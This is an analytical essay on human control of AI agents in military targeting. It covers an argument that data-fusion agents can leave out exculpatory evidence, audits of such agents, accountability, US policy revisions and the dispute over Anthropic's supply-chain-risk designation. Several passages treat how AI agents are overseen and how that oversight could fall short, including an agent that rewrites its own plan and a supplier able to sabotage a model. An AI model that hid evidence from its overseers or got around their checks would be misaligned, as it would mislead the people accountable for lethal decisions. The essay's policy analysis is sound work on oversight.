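
Davidovic proposes a modest test for whether human judgment is present in a strike. That judgment should be part of an ordinary explanation of why this target was struck and not another. She compares the officer who approves a strike to a prosecutor who receives selected evidence from the police. They show that the suspect was in the area and owned the right type of gun, but leave out a video that supports his alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but what the police left out mostly explains why the suspect was wrongly charged.

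Davidovic argues that testing the agent beforehand doesn't answer this, because neither the developer's nor the commander's intentions can explain what an agent does after it has rewritten its own plan. She concludes that armed forces can't justifiably use such agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal settings, now or in the foreseeable future. Other uses may still be compatible with human control.

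But commanders relied on other people to select evidence long before AI. A general who receives a two-page summary from an intelligence staff doesn't see what the staff left out either. If that were enough to displace the general's judgment, few commanders would ever have exercised any. Davidovic can reply that the staff were people, so human judgment still entered the explanation, and that the general could question them. That difference is real, but it means that replacing the staff with an AI agent mainly removes the analysts' judgment. Whether this makes strikes worse depends on how well anyone can check the agent.

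Davidovic's recommendations are also milder than her conclusion. She considers a ban unrealistic because armed forces are already adopting these agents, so she asks instead for better testing, safeguards that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome. But if a use can't be justified, the difficulty of banning it doesn't make it acceptable.

### Commanders in charge, at speed

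The Pentagon holds that people already control these weapons through the chain of command, and that delays can also kill people. A missile launcher that escapes during an hour's review may fire on a town that evening. Soldiers under attack may die waiting for an air strike. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, rivals use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy must account for what adversaries will bring to the battlefield. If AI makes strikes more precise, as the White House also claims, slower adoption could also lead to more civilian deaths.

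On this view, a commander does not need to follow each step of an AI agent's reasoning. Commanders already answer for pilots, artillery and intelligence that they can't check in detail, and they could answer for an agent in the same way.

Holding someone accountable for a death, however, does not prevent it. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", but no corrective action can undo a missile strike on a school. The memorandum's paragraph on commanders' accountability concerns censorship, surveillance and privacy, and doesn't mention wrongful strikes.

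The argument from speed is strong for missile defence and moving launchers but much weaker for buildings. Even where speed matters, an armed force can keep most of the time it has saved without cutting the review. In the earlier example of analysts preparing targets, software would cut the total time per target from six hours to 65 minutes, even with a full hour's review. The force would need many more reviewers to handle the larger number of targets, but this would not delay any single strike.

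### What evidence could settle

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as whether letting a machine choose whom to kill offends human dignity, but much of it is about questions of fact that people could answer.

Santoro and the advocates of mandatory approval disagree about whether late review catches errors. The experiments with pilots, students and radiologists show that people miss many of a machine's mistakes, and the inquiries into Kabul and Kunduz show that officers do too. But no published study has measured how many wrong targets officers approve. An air force could plant wrong targets in an exercise and give half of the officers a fresh image from a separate source. If those officers caught nearly all the errors, mandatory approval would be worth the delay. If they did no better than the officers without the image, Santoro would have a stronger case than the one he makes.

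Armed forces already settle some trade-offs in advance. American target review, for example, sets a cutoff for expected civilian deaths and sends cases above it to a more senior person. But the law of proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, and the advantage of destroying a particular bridge can change within hours. Designers can probably set in advance how certain a system must be about what it is hitting, but it is much harder to set how many civilian deaths a target would justify.

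Davidovic argues that people can't supervise a data-fusion agent in real time, so another AI would have to do it. People can still audit its work more slowly. If analysts rebuilt 150 randomly chosen target files from the raw data and found no omitted evidence that a site was civilian, they could be 95 percent confident that the agent omits such evidence in at most about 2 percent of its files. At five hours a file, the audit would take 750 hours, which is feasible before a campaign but not during one. Davidovic's argument is stronger for an agent with memory, because such an agent changes as it works and last month's audit may no longer describe it.

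A recent photograph or public map is an easier check for buildings, because it can expose a wrong conclusion no matter how the agent reached it. This works less well for people, since a photograph rarely shows whether a man belongs to a militia.

The Pentagon could most easily supply evidence on the drawbacks of delay. Its strike records should show how many targets in Iran moved or fired between approval and attack. An analyst could use those figures to estimate how many would have escaped if each review had lasted an hour longer. Without such an estimate, the general claim that speed wins wars is little help in deciding whether to spend another half hour reviewing a strike on a particular building.

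### Who answers for a mistake

The Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. That doesn't determine how to divide the blame among those people.

Military justice already distinguishes between honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and Santoro would apply that distinction to those who design, buy, test and deploy AI systems as well as to those who fire weapons. An engineer who followed established procedures would bear less responsibility than one who ignored a known fault, and a procurement officer who evaluated the system thoroughly would bear less than one who didn't.

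Graduated responsibility works best when somebody clearly behaved badly. At Minab, some people left the analyst's note unconnected to the target database, and others decided how quickly officers had to work. If each made only a small mistake in good faith, graduated responsibility might leave nobody seriously at fault for more than 150 deaths.

Davidovic expects agents to make responsibility harder, perhaps impossible, to assign, because investigators may be unable to reconstruct why an agent ranked one target above another. The officer who pressed "approve" is then the easiest person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

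It would be fairer to hold responsible whoever had the power to change the result. A commander who knows a check's measured miss rate and relies on the check anyway has made a decision he can defend or answer for. If nobody measured the rate, whoever fielded the system should answer for that. Senior people, who set the time limits and staffing, would then bear part of the responsibility and have a reason to pay for tests.

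### Rules under revision

The June memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed on September 3, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. The memorandum's instruction calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but does not mention human judgment. Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth in June to ask how the Pentagon was protecting troops and allies from mistakes in a rewrite on such a "compressed" schedule, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum also orders a review every year. Rounds expects any policy to be out of date within six months, which is a reason to review it annually but also to put the basic requirements somewhere more stable.

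The definition the Pentagon chooses in the revision bears directly on Davidovic's concern. The directive's reviews cover weapons, so they may not include an agent that only assembles evidence for a human officer. Under the broader definition that CSIS proposes, senior officials would have to review such agents too.

The Autonomous Warfare Command, which will use these weapons, is being set up. Vincent reports that the November memo on the command set December 4 for instructing the services on careers in robotics and the end of December for consulting Congress about the command's powers.

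Congress has not settled the matter either. The House passed its 2027 defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). An earlier subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and an update to policy on autonomous systems. In the Senate, a vote to take up the committee's bill failed on July 14, with 50 in favour and 46 against, and senators made a new motion on July 27 (LegiScan, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the measure by its Senate bill number in mid-November, and no final version appears to have become law by early December.

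The Senate committee's text would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It is more specific than the directive because it requires supervision, a way to intervene and "ultimate human responsibility", but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Republican majority accepted language that came largely from two senior Democrats, so these provisions may survive negotiations with the House.

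The bill relies heavily on testing, as Santoro's approach would. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to show that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. LawAI notes that the 2026 defence act already requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, and the June memorandum ordered standard testing methods within 120 days. Commanders will learn little from either if too few people are left to run the tests.

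The Senate text requires a human decision only for nuclear weapons. It would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, but not in nuclear targeting, where a separate bill from Gillibrand proposed banning it. A president could therefore make the launch decision personally while relying on targets that an agent had selected, which is the situation Davidovic describes, with far more lives at stake.

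International talks have produced similar wording but no binding rule. Governments discussing autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have worked from a December 2025 draft that calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Davidovic reports growing agreement that people may exercise this judgment before they deploy a weapon, which would allow some fully autonomous weapons. The Geneva conference in November ended without opening negotiations on a treaty. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same month, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). "Involved" could also refer to an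 approving officer, a designer or a commander who set the rules a month earlier.

### What suppliers will allow

A company that sells an AI model can also restrict what the buyer does with it through its terms of use, which are a kind of permission limit written by an outside party. In January 2026 the Pentagon moved to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented, including designating the company a supply-chain risk.

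Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the best current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. That is a serious reason for the company to restrict such use, because a developer may know about weaknesses in a model that the buyer does not. The Pentagon argued that troops can't depend on a tool whose maker can interfere with it, and that the law, not a company, should determine what the armed forces may do. One reason to leave that decision to the law is that voters can remove a government but have no say in a supplier's terms.

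These arguments partly concern different actions, refusing a sale and disabling a model already in use. If a company refuses beforehand to sell a model for autonomous weapons, the military can look for another supplier, but disabling the model in the middle of an operation could get soldiers killed. The June memorandum addresses the more dangerous case by requiring that no company be able to disable, degrade or block a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The limit on changes could also make the systems safer, because an unannounced update would undermine earlier tests. But a demand for "any lawful use" also removes restrictions that a company states openly before the sale.

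The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it.

A supplier's terms are weak protection against wrongful strikes. Anthropic's restriction covered fully autonomous weapons, so it would not have stopped officers from using Claude to help prepare targets they then approved. A supplier also has trouble enforcing terms on a classified network it can't inspect. And if one company refuses a use, a competitor may accept it.

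On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

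The majority's reasoning could affect other suppliers, because any company that trains and updates a model can influence what it does. A company could use the same access to sabotage a targeting agent or to repair a dangerous fault in it. An armed force that shuts its suppliers out must therefore find and fix such faults itself, or have a way to approve an urgent repair before the next strike.
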